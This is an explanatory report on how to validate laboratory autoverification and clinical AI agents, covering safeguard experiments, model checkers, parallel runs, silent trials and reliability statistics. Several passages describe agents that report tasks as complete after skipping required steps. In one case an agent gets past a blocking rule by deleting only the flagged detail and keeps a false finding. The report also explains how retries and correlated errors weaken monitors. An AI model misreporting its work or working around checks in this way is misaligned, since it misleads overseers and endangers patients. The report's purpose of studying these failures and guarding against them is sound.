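No laboratory seems to have published such a test of an agent, or any study in which a language model decides whether to release results. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, who reviewed the literature up to August 2026, describe language models that explain results to patients, interpret reports and answer questions about laboratory errors. The only system in their review that verifies whole reports is a random forest, which combines many decision trees and doesn't use a language model.

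One study in the review comes closer. Its researchers asked GPT-4 to recognise simulated drip-fluid contamination, and it did worse than trained healthcare professionals. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current models. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 written cases. They scored the models' diagnoses and advice, but didn't ask the models to decide whether to release or hold a result.

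The nearest substitute is a group of experiments in which agents read simulated patient records and write to them, such as by ordering a test. These experiments can show how agents fail and what happens when other software checks their work. They are not a basis for estimating how often agents would err in a laboratory, because none of the agents released laboratory results and the researchers deliberately made many of the cases misleading.

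### Six agents and three levels of safeguard

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, ran the most detailed of these experiments at the Charité hospital in Berlin. They drafted 48 fictional cases with the help of a language model, and three radiologists revised them and agreed on how each should be handled. In 16 cases, the agent had to record a finding and whether anyone had told the referring doctor about it. In another 16, it drafted the radiology section for a tumour board, a meeting where specialists plan a patient's cancer treatment. In the last 16, it updated the status of a recommended follow-up scan.

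Every case had a clean version with consistent documents. For 43 cases, the researchers also wrote a version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. In one case, a transfer letter placed a collapsed lung on the left, while the hospital's own report placed it on the right. None of these statements included an instruction to the agent. Six agents attempted each of the resulting 91 variants at three levels of safeguard, for a total of 1,638 attempts, or episodes.

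At the first level, the software checked only permissions and basic consistency, such as whether the patient existed. The second level added 11 fixed rules, which checked, for example, that the cited version of a document existed and that a claimed event, such as a call to the referring doctor, appeared in the record. The third level added a language model, Gemma-4-31B, which checked each proposed entry against every document the agent could open, looking for contradictions, missing findings and statements that were more certain than their source.

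When a safeguard blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry twice. A separate program, which used no language model, later compared every saved statement with the radiologists' answers. Errors that could immediately affect the patient's care, such as recording a finding on the wrong side, were classed as high-severity.

| Safeguards | Episodes with a high-severity error | 95% interval | Clean cases | Misleading cases |
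|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 12.7–26.2% | 14.9% | 25.0% |
| Fixed rules | 16.7% | 11.0–22.3% | 11.5% | 21.6% |
| Fixed rules and model checker | 13.2% | 8.0–18.4% | 8.3% | 17.4% |

The intervals overlap, but the study tested all three levels on the same cases, so it measured the differences between their rates more precisely than the rates themselves. The fixed rules lowered the rate by 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 6.1 to a rise of 0.5, so they may have had no effect. Adding the model checker lowered it by another 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3). Together, the two safeguards lowered it by 6.2 points (3.0 to 9.5), or about a third.

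These averages across agents were exploratory. The researchers had planned to analyse each agent separately, and in those analyses the interval included zero for every agent. An effect of this size would be hard to detect in a single agent with only 48 cases. A second exploratory analysis, which compared odds instead of percentage points, did find an effect of the rules alone (odds ratio 0.79, interval 0.65 to 0.96). The evidence for the two safeguards together is therefore firmer than the evidence for the rules alone, which depends on the method of analysis.

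The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a high-severity error in 7.3% of episodes and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. Even with both safeguards, GLM-5.3's rate was 14.6%, twice Claude's rate without them. Eminovic and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may have had an advantage because a Claude model helped draft the cases.

The rates also depend on a scoring convention. Some agents named an open problem but did not file the formal query that the task required. The program counted this as a high-severity error if the problem was serious. If those errors counted as medium-severity instead, the three averages would be about 12%, 11% and 8%, and the relative reduction would still be about a third.

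### How false statements got into the record

The logs show that agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the misleading episodes, and the figure was the same whether or not a high-severity error followed. Failing to open the document, and so missing its conflict with the hospital's own report, was therefore not the main cause of these errors. Of 268 high-severity errors in written statements, 156 cited the misleading document as their source. Claude Sonnet 5.5 opened it every time, and all 14 of its errors of this kind cited it. MiniMax M3 was the exception, since it often made errors without opening the document.

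Most of the agents had read the false statement and accepted it, so an instruction to read more carefully would not have helped them. The agents also made high-severity errors in 14.9% of the clean cases, where every document was consistent.

More than half of the high-severity errors (275 of 502) arose when the agent reported the task as complete, often after leaving out a required step. In the tasks where the larger model tested by Bellibatlu and colleagues placed an order on only some runs, it reported the task as complete in 61 of the 72 runs without an order. A missing order is hard for a safeguard to catch because there is no entry to check.

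A laboratory agent could make the same kind of error by searching only part of a patient's record and reporting that there is no earlier potassium result. The delta check would then not run. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), a set of 18,000 test tasks on simulated charts, lists claiming that something is absent after an incomplete search as one way an agent can fail. The middleware can prevent the agent's error from skipping the check by searching for earlier results itself, as it does under written rules.

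### Why plausible errors pass the rules

In one Berlin case, an automated image analysis had flagged a possible clot in the patient's lung arteries. The hospital's CT report was still a draft, and an outside scan from two days earlier had shown no clot. An agent submitted an entry that said a clot was definitely absent, cited the outside scan and marked the report as final. A fixed rule blocked the entry because nobody had released a final report. The agent removed the claim about the report's status and resubmitted the rest. The revised entry passed both the rules and the model checker, so the record stated that the patient had no clot.

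The rule worked as intended. The outside scan was a genuine document, and the agent cited it correctly. The fixed rules did not check whether the scan still described the patient two days later, because that was a medical question that required interpreting the document.

Suppose a ward note says a patient has chronically high potassium, but a doctor copied the sentence from another patient's file. An agent might rely on the note to release a potassium result of 6.4 from a sample contaminated with EDTA. A rule could confirm that the note exists, is recent and is in the right patient's file without catching the error.

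Written autoverification rules have an advantage here because many of them compare a result with another measurement. The consistency rule for potassium and calcium could still hold this result for review, regardless of the ward note. This is a reason to expect fixed rules to do better around a laboratory agent than they did in Berlin, where most of the evidence was text.

A specimen mix-up can defeat both kinds of rule, because the measurements agree with each other and the label agrees with the record.

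### What a block means when the agent can try again

When autoverification holds a result, a person makes the decision instead of the software. In the Berlin experiment, a blocked entry went back to the agent that had written it. No person saw the blocked entry, and the agent's next version could go straight into the record.

The safeguards often worked. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to record that the investigation of a lung nodule was complete, although the latest report recommended a biopsy. The safeguards blocked the entry twice. On the third attempt, the agent recorded that the nodule had grown and that the plan had changed to a biopsy. Across the study, no high-severity error reached the record in 129 of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block, meaning a block of an entry that was wrong.

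In the other 41 (24%), one did. A fixed rule blocks the same entry every time, so the agent has to change something, but it only has to change what the rule checks. The agent can learn what the rule checks from the reason sent back with the block. In the lung clot case, this led it to correct the report's status and keep the false finding.

Retrying weakens a model checker in another way, because its verdict on the same statement can vary. If a checker blocks a certain false statement 80% of the time, the statement has a 20% chance of passing on one attempt. If the agent can submit it three times and the verdicts are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A laboratory that measures the checker's detection rate on single entries would therefore overestimate the protection it gives, so the laboratory has to test the agent, the safeguards and the retries together.

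Most of the blocks were false alarms. With fixed rules alone, 71 of 196 blocks (36%) were justified, and with both safeguards, 191 of 595 (32%) were. Half of the rules' false alarms came from one rule, which rejected any claim about a status that the researchers had not defined a check for. As with delta checks, a smaller share of alarms were justified when errors were rare. The rules blocked Claude Sonnet 5.5, the most accurate agent, 35 times, and only 4 of those blocks were justified.

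These false alarms did little visible harm in Berlin, where the share of tasks completed correctly rose slightly, from 60.1% to 64.9%. After each one, the agent had to try again. But there were 595 blocks in only 546 episodes, so if every block had gone to a person, staff would have had to review more than one entry per task on average.

Safeguards can also prevent errors by stopping the agent from completing its task. In the collapsed-lung case, they blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times, each time unnecessarily. The agent then sent a query and finished. The episode contained no high-severity error, but the summary never reached the record.

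A laboratory could let an agent retry when the block concerns form, such as a missing citation, and send the result to a person when the block concerns content. The reviewer would need to see both the first and last versions, because the last may no longer contain the detail that triggered the block. The laboratory would also need to count how often agents correct the error after a block and how often they only remove the part that triggered it.

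### Why a second model is not an independent check

With permissions only, no agent made a high-severity error on 21 of the 48 Berlin cases, while all six did on three. Given their individual error rates, all six would have made one on fewer than 1 case in 400 if their errors had been unrelated, but they did on 1 in 16. The agents came from six different companies, so a laboratory can't assume that a second model will catch what the first one misses just because another company made it.

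Part of this overlap may come from the reference standard. If the radiologists' answer to a case was debatable, all six agents could have lost marks for giving the same defensible alternative. No independent radiologist checked how the program scored the agents.

A stronger checker did not solve the problem either. Eminovic and colleagues repeated the third level for two of the agents, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Gemma-4-31B. Sonnet imposed 135 blocks instead of 240, and about the same share were justified. The rate of high-severity errors was 2.1 percentage points higher (interval −4.3 to +8.4). This was a single run with two agents, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The researchers suspect that the remaining errors looked well supported to any model that read the same documents.

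*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used planted errors to measure how much models' judgments overlap. The study used MedAgentBench, a simulated patient record with 300 tasks written by doctors. Ghafouri took 193 correct solutions, some from agents and some scripted, and made 416 copies with one error each. Six open models then judged the copies and the originals separately. Each model's score was the share of faulty copies it flagged minus the share of originals it flagged, so a model that flagged everything would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1.

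The two best models each scored 0.81, and all six combined scored about 0.85. The six detected 84% of the errors on average, and a majority vote detected 87%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the vote would have detected about 95%.

Combining the models with fixed rules helped more. Ghafouri's rule checker looked for things like the right patient, the correct dose and any laboratory check required before an order.

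| Planted error | Number | Detected by fixed rules | Detected by majority of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 100% | 90% |
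| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| All | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the majority vote detected 97% of the errors (interval 95% to 98%). The rules could not detect a valid code for the wrong test, which the models detected easily. The models were worst at detecting misreported values, which a program can find by comparing two numbers. They sometimes found the discrepancy and still passed the entry. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 wrong "safe" verdicts, and nine of them mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record.

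The 97% is hard to reconcile with Berlin, where a similar combination removed only about a third of the serious errors. The main reason is probably that the errors were of different kinds. A tenfold overdose or another patient's number contradicts the instructions or the record, so a checker with access to both can find it. Many of the Berlin errors agreed with a document in the record that was itself wrong. Ghafouri's checkers also only had to flag an error, while the Berlin agents could try again after a block. A laboratory that plants only obvious contradictions in its test set will therefore overestimate its safeguards.

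Ghafouri's figures also can't be used to estimate the rules' false alarms fairly, because the study included only solutions that had passed the rules. The models' warnings would again be less reliable where errors are rare. If 1% of an agent's solutions were faulty, only 25% of the best model's warnings would be right, compared with 63% if 5% were faulty.

A checker's performance depends heavily on what it can read. When the models were given only the agent's final answer, they could not tell faulty solutions from correct ones and flagged 56% of the correct ones. Adding the agent's actions helped, and adding the data returned by the record system raised the score by a further 0.39. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall score and lowered the score for misreported values by 0.18. A laboratory should therefore give a model checker the original data and test whether it does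 better without the agent's reasoning.

Written guidance can help too. In *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026), a model rated each step of an agent's diagnosis. Its ratings reliably separated correct diagnoses from incorrect ones only when it had the relevant clinical guideline. But the Berlin checker already had the written policy for each task and still missed many errors.

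### Benchmark scores and repeated runs

MedAgentBench has become a common test for clinical agents, and the scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In Ghafouri's runs with the original version, gpt-oss 120B passed 48% of the time and Qwen3 32B 45%. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite 91% for GPT-4.1 with the second version, whose developers had rewritten the instructions and given the agent better tools. According to *Medmarks* (2026), the second version also adds an instruction to the agent's memory after each failure. If those failures occurred on the test tasks, the score would be too favourable, as VALAB's was when its developers tested it on the reports they had used to correct it. MedAgentBench's developers added 300 new tasks to check whether the improvement carried over.

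An agent can pass without having worked safely. Ghafouri deleted a required laboratory check from 38 solutions, and the original grader accepted all of them because the final order was still correct.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks, adapted from 100 real consultations between family doctors and specialists and averaging 27 tool calls each. The agent's orders changed the simulated record, which programs then checked, and a language model graded the reasoning and written notes. The best of 12 models in May 2026, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single run. Companies have since released stronger models, so 46% is no longer the limit of what agents can do.

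GPT-5.5 succeeded on all three runs for only 28% of the tasks. So when it completed a task on one run, it failed the same task on at least one of the other two about four times in ten.

The Berlin study measured repeatability by running the two agents hosted on the hospital's own server, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, three times each on the whole set. Pairs of runs agreed on whether an episode contained a high-severity error in 87.5% to 89.3% of episodes, with a kappa of 0.59 to 0.66.

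These figures also show how much a laboratory could gain by running an agent twice and accepting only what both runs agree on. Suppose that each run makes a high-severity error in 20% of episodes and that the two runs disagree in 12%, close to the Berlin results. In half of the disagreements, or 6% of all episodes, only the first run is wrong. The second run would therefore expose about 30% of the first run's errors, and somewhat more if the two runs sometimes made different errors in the same episode. If the runs were independent, it would expose 80%.

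## Parallel running and staged release

Simulated records leave out much of what can go wrong with a particular laboratory's instruments, messages and patients. Laboratories therefore usually try the software on live results before they let it release any. In this parallel run, the software decides on each result, but the laboratory withholds its output and people still release every result.

Laboratories usually begin in a test database, a separate copy of the laboratory information system that cannot send anything to a patient's record. After the parallel run, the laboratory turns on automatic release for one test or a group of tests, and extends it if that goes well. Rimac and colleagues advise starting with common automated tests, such as routine chemistry or blood counts. A laboratory can leave out certain analysers or age groups, such as newborns. It can also begin with a version that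 checks results only when a staff member clicks a button, and move to immediate release later.

The laboratory should decide beforehand what would stop or reverse the rollout. During the parallel run, staff have to investigate any result that a reviewer held but the software would have released. Once release has begun, a false release, a rise in complaints or an unexplained jump in the pass rate would be reason to turn autoverification off.

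China's National Health Commission's *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Quantitative Test Results* (2018) requires an off-switch and a way to exclude chosen samples while the system is running. It also requires enough staff to take over reviewing, since a laboratory that has cut its reviewers can't really use the switch. CITS's *Medical laboratory—Technical specification for artificial intelligence autoverification of urinalysis results* (2025), a Chinese standard that covers learned models, adds written procedures for recalling reports and for restarting.

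### A parallel run in Shenyang

*Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2019) describes the whole sequence at a large hospital in Shenyang, China. The rules covered four clotting tests. Three measure how many seconds plasma takes to clot under different conditions, and the fourth measures fibrinogen, the protein that forms the clot. The researchers based the limit checks partly on the 5th and 95th percentiles of results from about 157,000 samples from 2016.

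The team first ran the rules on old results. The rules held all 246 abnormal results that the team had chosen as a test. They would have released 29,165 (77.1%) of the 37,821 reports from January to March 2017.

The parallel run began in May 2017. The rules ran on separate computers that sent nothing to patients' records, while a technologist and a senior specialist reviewed and released every report as before.

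| | May 2017 | June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 13,949 | 14,295 |
| Software would release | 10,828 (77.6%) | 11,257 (78.7%) |
| Software would release, reviewers would hold | 5 | 0 |
| Software would hold, reviewers would release | 2,263 | 2,146 |
| Both would hold | 858 | 892 |

The reviewers attributed the five disagreements in the third row to tiny or partial clots that the analyser had not detected. A clot in the tube uses up fibrinogen, so the fibrinogen result falls and the clotting times lengthen. In these five samples, each value was acceptable alone but the combination was suspicious. The team changed the consistency rules to hold such combinations, and there were no further cases in June.

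The replay had not revealed this gap, perhaps because the archive contained only reports that people had released. The clotted samples that reviewers had caught may therefore have been missing from it.

The hospital turned on automatic release in July. Over the next six months the software handled 83,699 samples and released 78.9% of them. The median time from receiving a sample to reporting it was 101 minutes, down from 126 in the same months of the previous year.

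June's result is good evidence that the new rules worked. At May's rate, the software would have made about five false releases in June, and the chance of it making none would have been about 0.5%. The result is weaker evidence about errors in general, because the reviewers were the reference standard. Wang and colleagues do not state whether the reviewers could see the software's verdicts. They acknowledge that the error rate is difficult to assess, and rely on the fact that patients and clinicians reported no obvious mistakes in nearly two years.

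### What a clean count proves

The National Health Commission's standard recommends that a laboratory validate its system for at least three months and/or on at least 50,000 reports before launch. If no real report triggers a rule, staff can test it with a simulated one. Staff should then recheck automatically released reports every year, for at least 10 working days and/or on at least 5,000 reports. The required accuracy is 100%, and the laboratory must correct and retest anything that falls short. After a change of instrument, rule or software, the laboratory chooses how many reports to check.

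Laboratories still use the standard. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues followed it for emergency blood counts in *Validation and application of autoverification rules for blood analysis* (2026), and CITS adopted the same numbers for AI review of urine tests. Neither standard explains where the numbers come from, but we can calculate what they prove.

Suppose that each release has the same probability p of being wrong, and that errors occur independently. The chance that n releases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

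p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the error rate. The table applies it to the system described by Jin and colleagues, which issued about 80,000 automatic reports a day.

| Releases checked without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Errors a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 80 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 48 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 5 |

One validation target for Jin and colleagues' system was 3,000 reports per assay. Finding no errors in that many reports would not by itself rule out 80 errors a day, though the true number may be much lower.

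Even these limits are too low. Only released reports count towards n, and at Shenyang's pass rate about 39,000 of every 50,000 reports would be released. The formula also holds only if reviewers recognise every error. If they notice only about a quarter, as the worst chemist in Oosterhuis's experiment did, the limit for 50,000 releases with no detected errors rises to 0.024%, or 19 errors a day.

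The words "and/or" weaken the standard further by letting a laboratory meet either requirement alone. A company that issues 80,000 automatic reports a day can collect 50,000 in 15 hours, before the test period has included a weekend shift or a new batch of reagent. A small laboratory can stop after three months with a few thousand reports. Requiring both the time and the number would fix both problems, although small laboratories might need years to reach 50,000.

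### The limits of testing for rare failures

Engineers met this problem earlier with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years. Correcting faults as they appear doesn't make such tests practical, because the rarest faults take the longest to find.

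In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an observer with no prior opinion of a program that has run without failure for a time t₀. Under their assumptions, the observer should put the chance that it runs without failure for a further time t at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%.

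The same formula applies to reports. After 3,000 clean releases, the chance that all of the next day's 80,000 are correct is 3,000/83,000, or 3.6%. After 50,000 clean releases, it is 38%. Someone with good reasons to expect reliable software can be more confident, but that confidence then comes mostly from those reasons rather than from the number of clean releases.

Laboratories can accept a much higher error rate than aircraft makers can. Showing that fewer than 1 release in 10,000 is wrong takes about 30,000 releases without an error, which is feasible, while showing that fewer than 1 in a million is wrong takes 3 million.

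Butler and Finelli allow an exception for software that makes decisions slowly in use and quickly in testing. Autoverification seems to qualify, because a computer can replay years of reports in a short time. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to determine whether each answer was right. Jin and colleagues' staff took 240 hours to review 3,000 hepatitis B reports, so at that speed 3 million would take 240,000 hours.

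Later work qualified the conclusion without overturning it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, pointed out that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible, so doubts about how testers judge the answers had become more important. They also put more emphasis on evidence that a program contains no faults.

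That last kind of evidence can make a modest count of clean reports much more convincing. Suppose staff are 70% sure that a rule set's logic is faultless, and that if it isn't, it errs on 1 report in 10,000. After 3,000 clean reports, they can be 76% sure that it is faultless (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) = 0.76). After 50,000, they can be 99.7% sure.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies a more cautious version of this reasoning to self-driving cars. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses the same 70% for a nuclear reactor's protection system. It shows that clean tests cannot reduce confidence in a system that may be perfect, even if the tests might not be independent. If perfection is ruled out, doubts about independence can reduce confidence even as clean tests accumulate.

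### Why written rules could manage with small counts

Staff can defend a figure such as 70% for written rules because they can read each rule and test it at its limits. Even then, the figure applies only to the logic, because correct rules can still be incomplete, as the cortisol rules were. There is no comparable reason to think that a large neural network or an agent never errs.

Readable rules also make errors easier to correct. In Shenyang, the reviewers traced all five false releases to one gap, and anyone could see from the new rules how they would handle other samples. If a new rule can only turn releases into holds, the clean releases already counted remain valid evidence, and staff need to check only the new rule and the extra holds.

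Retraining a learned model offers no such guarantee. A developer might add the five clotted samples to the training data and get a model that holds them but releases others that the old model held. The laboratory would have to restart the count. It can avoid this by leaving the model unchanged and adding a written rule that holds the suspicious combination.

### Counting an agent's errors

The 3/n rule also assumes that errors are independent, but an agent that misreads a new template for ward notes may misread it for every patient on the ward. Written rules can fail in clusters too, as Mayo's did when the haemolysis message changed.

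Suppose a faulty update or message affects every report on the day it occurs. A three-month parallel run may contain 50,000 reports, but it covers only about 90 days. If all of those days are clean, the laboratory can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 3.3% of days are bad, which still allows 12 bad days a year.

*AgentS4D* (2026), a safety test for agents, accounts for such dependence in its intervals by resampling whole tasks, each with all its runs. A laboratory could resample whole days or wards in the same way. This works only if the parallel run contains some errors. If it contains none, the laboratory has to count clean days or wards instead of clean reports.

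In principle, each new model version requires the count to start again from zero. If a vendor updates its model every quarter, a three-month parallel run ends just as the vendor replaces the version it tested. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes clinical trials of AI as often evaluating moving targets.

Some of the old evidence may carry over if there is reason to believe that the change made nothing worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much such evidence adds for a self-driving vehicle that moves to new driving conditions. After 200 clean trials in the new conditions, confidence in the vehicle's safety was 84.4% with no earlier trials and about 89.9% with 1,000. Earlier trials beyond 1,000 would have added little. The calculation relied on a 90% belief that the new conditions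 were no worse, supported by data on how often difficult situations occurred in the old and new conditions. A laboratory that knows only that its vendor has updated the model has no similar basis for that belief.

A parallel run can also miss rare cases. If a certain type of contamination occurs in 1 sample in 100,000, there is a 61% chance that a run of 50,000 samples doesn't include any. Even when a group does appear, the total number of samples overstates how well it has been tested. If the 50,000 include 100 samples from newborns, finding no errors among those 100 shows only that the error rate for newborns is below about 3%. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for self-driving vehicles, therefore estimates a separate failure probability for each situation. A laboratory could do the same for each test, ward and age group.

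If no newborn's sample arrives during the parallel run, staff can still read written rules to see how they would handle one, but they have to test a learned model or an agent to find out.

### Reviewers who see the answer

A parallel run also depends on reviewers making up their own minds. In Jin and colleagues' study, however, reviewers saw the software's verdict first. If the software is right 999 times in 1,000, a reviewer who always agrees with it will be right just as often, and has little reason to look closely.

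There is little direct evidence on how often laboratory reviewers defer to software. In the Croatian study, specialists judged the software's decisions, and deference may partly explain their high agreement with it. Farrell's volunteers, by contrast, often overruled correct predictions, but their cases included many mix-ups, which gave them far more reason to be suspicious than routine work would.

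Even partial deference makes a clean record much less informative. Suppose reviewers would notice 70% of errors on their own, but accept the software's verdict on half of the reports without checking. They would then find 35% of its errors. A clean run of 50,000 releases would provide only as much evidence as 17,500 fully checked ones, and the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.017%, or 14 errors a day among 80,000 reports.

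The simplest remedy is to hide the verdict until the reviewer has decided. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends this order for models that help clinicians choose heart drugs. A fixed version of the model first runs with its predictions hidden from clinicians. In a later study, clinicians see the predictions and their responses are measured.

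Agents that write explanations are harder to review because no single correct text exists to compare theirs with. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) observes that clinicians cannot review such text as fast as models produce it, and that developers often use another model as the judge. If developers also use the judge's scores to choose between versions, the judge becomes part of the system it was supposed to measure. A laboratory would then need the final parallel run to be reviewed by humans, or by a judge that was not used to choose the version.

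### Silent trials of clinical AI

Medical researchers call a parallel run of an AI model a silent trial. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) define it as running a frozen model on live data in the place where it is meant to work, with its predictions hidden from clinicians. *STEP* cites a review that found 75 such evaluations in 16 countries. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that there is still no formal guidance for these trials and that researchers differ in how they describe and report them.

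*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in Toronto that showed why silent trials are worth doing. The model being tested used ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney was obstructed and would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on stored images. In a silent trial with images of 523 kidneys, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it classified every kidney as obstructed.

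The researchers first suspected differences in the patients' ages and in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for these raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting them raised the AUC to 0.85, and after retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

This resembles the failure at Mayo, where a new instrument's message stopped the haemolysis hold from working. Replaying stored data is unlikely to reveal such faults, because the data are in the old format.

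Other models have performed about as well live as in earlier tests. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested a model that predicts from microscope images whether a lung cancer has an EGFR mutation, which determines the choice of drug. Its AUC was 0.896 on samples of primary tumours collected before the trial and 0.890 in the silent trial.

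The model works somewhat like release and hold. Samples with very low scores count as negative and those with very high scores as positive, while the rest go to a rapid laboratory test. The researchers fixed the thresholds before the trial. Depending on the threshold, using the model could avoid up to 43% of rapid tests while screening about as accurately as the rapid test alone.

Hospitals can also make the counting more reliable. Three institutions have run this model silently using the STEP software, which records the model's version with every decision and doesn't process the same image twice with the same version. A laboratory testing an agent needs similar records so that it doesn't add together clean results from different versions.

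Both trials tested image models, and their predictions could later be compared with the surgeons' decision in Toronto and the gene sequence in the cancer study. A decision to release a potassium result can seldom be checked in a similar way. Trials of agents are also scarce. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* reports almost no prospective evaluation of generative and semi-autonomous systems among the 8,532 registered studies it analysed.

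A silent trial has one advantage over replay for validating an agent. The sample is often still in the laboratory, so staff can make any repeat measurement the agent requests and return the real result.

### Getting more from each checked report

Laboratories can't review enough reports to prove that errors are very rare, but they can learn more from each report through blinded double review. Two people judge the same reports without seeing the software's decision or each other's. The laboratory can then also estimate how many errors they both missed.

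Suppose two reviewers each find 20 errors among the same 5,000 released reports, and 14 of the errors are the same. The second reviewer found 70% of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer also found about 70% of all errors, there are about 29 in total. Together the reviewers found 26, so about three remain. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for anyone to spot, such as a mix-up between two patients with ordinary results. Planting a few known errors among the reports would reveal this problem.

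**Weighted sampling.** A laboratory can also check more of the results that are most likely to be wrong. *Periodic revalidation of autoverification for blood analysis* (2020) describes a hospital that tracked 528,010 blood counts and examined 600 under the microscope, 300 of which had triggered a rule. This is an efficient way to study results that the rules hold, but the other 300, even if all correct, would only rule out a false-release rate above 1%.

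To study false releases, the laboratory should sample risky releases more heavily than routine ones. Suppose 5% of releases are risky, for instance because the patient has no earlier result. A random sample of 3,000 releases would include about 150 risky ones, and finding no errors among them would put an upper limit of 2% on their error rate. If the laboratory instead checks 1,500 risky and 1,500 routine releases and again finds no errors, the upper limit falls to 0.2% for risky releases and rises from about 0.1% to 0.2% for routine ones.

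The laboratory then has to weight the results. If it finds three errors among the risky releases and none among the routine ones, the estimated overall error rate is 5% of 0.2%, or 0.01%. Dividing 3 by 3,000 would give 0.1%, which is ten times higher.

A laboratory need not fix the size of the parallel run in advance. Suppose it would accept 1 false release in 10,000 but not 1 in 1,000, and tolerates a 5% risk of deciding wrongly in either case. A standard sequential test would accept the software after about 3,270 releases without an error. Each error would add about 2,560 releases to the number required. The test would reject the software if a second error occurred within the first 1,840 releases or a third within the first 4,400.

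If the count restarts at zero after each error, as in Jin and colleagues' method, no system is ever rejected. A system that errs once in 1,000 releases would, even if nobody improved its software, eventually make 3,000 error-free releases in a row, after about 19,000 releases on average. The laboratory should therefore report how many times it restarted the count.

The laboratory can also limit how many results the software may release each day. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping. This approach restricts early use so that little can go wrong, and each period without failures justifies a wider release.

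A laboratory could set the cap using the 3/n rule. After n clean checks, the error rate is probably below 3/n, so a cap of n/3 releases a day keeps the expected number of errors at or below one a day. After 3,000 clean checks, the software could release 1,000 results a day. Releasing 80,000 a day would require 240,000 clean checks. Only releases that someone has checked count towards n, so staff would have to keep reviewing a sample as the cap rises. After a new model version, the cap would return to its starting level.

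The laboratory should choose at random which eligible results the software may release under the cap. If the laboratory starts with the easiest results, a clean record is weak evidence about the harder ones it adds later.

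## Monitoring, audits and failures in routine use

Once the software releases results without review, laboratories mostly measure how much work and time it saves. *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski, Davis and colleagues, 2014) describes one of the longest records, from the University of Iowa. Over 13 years, the chemistry laboratory moved from simple rules in its laboratory information system to a large set in middleware, and the share of results released without review rose from 40% to 99.5%. By the end, the software also released a high percentage of critical values. The share was lowest for a few tests, such as some drug levels, for which staff often have to dilute samples and enter results by hand.

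At 99.5% autoverification, people review one result in 200. The Iowa rules caught some very rare faults, such as an albumin result higher than total protein. Albumin is one of the proteins in the total, so this is impossible, and it usually meant that the analyser had drawn too little sample or an air bubble. But with people reviewing so few results, the laboratory will almost always release a result whose error no rule describes.

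A newer system at a university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey, releases 71% of results but only 21% of complete tubes, because one failed test holds up a tube's report. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time for clinical chemistry* (Çinpolat, 2026) reports that the median time to a result fell from 47 to 41 minutes for emergency tests and from 80 to 68 minutes for routine ones. The thyroid rule set mentioned earlier cut the median more, from 122 to 89 minutes.

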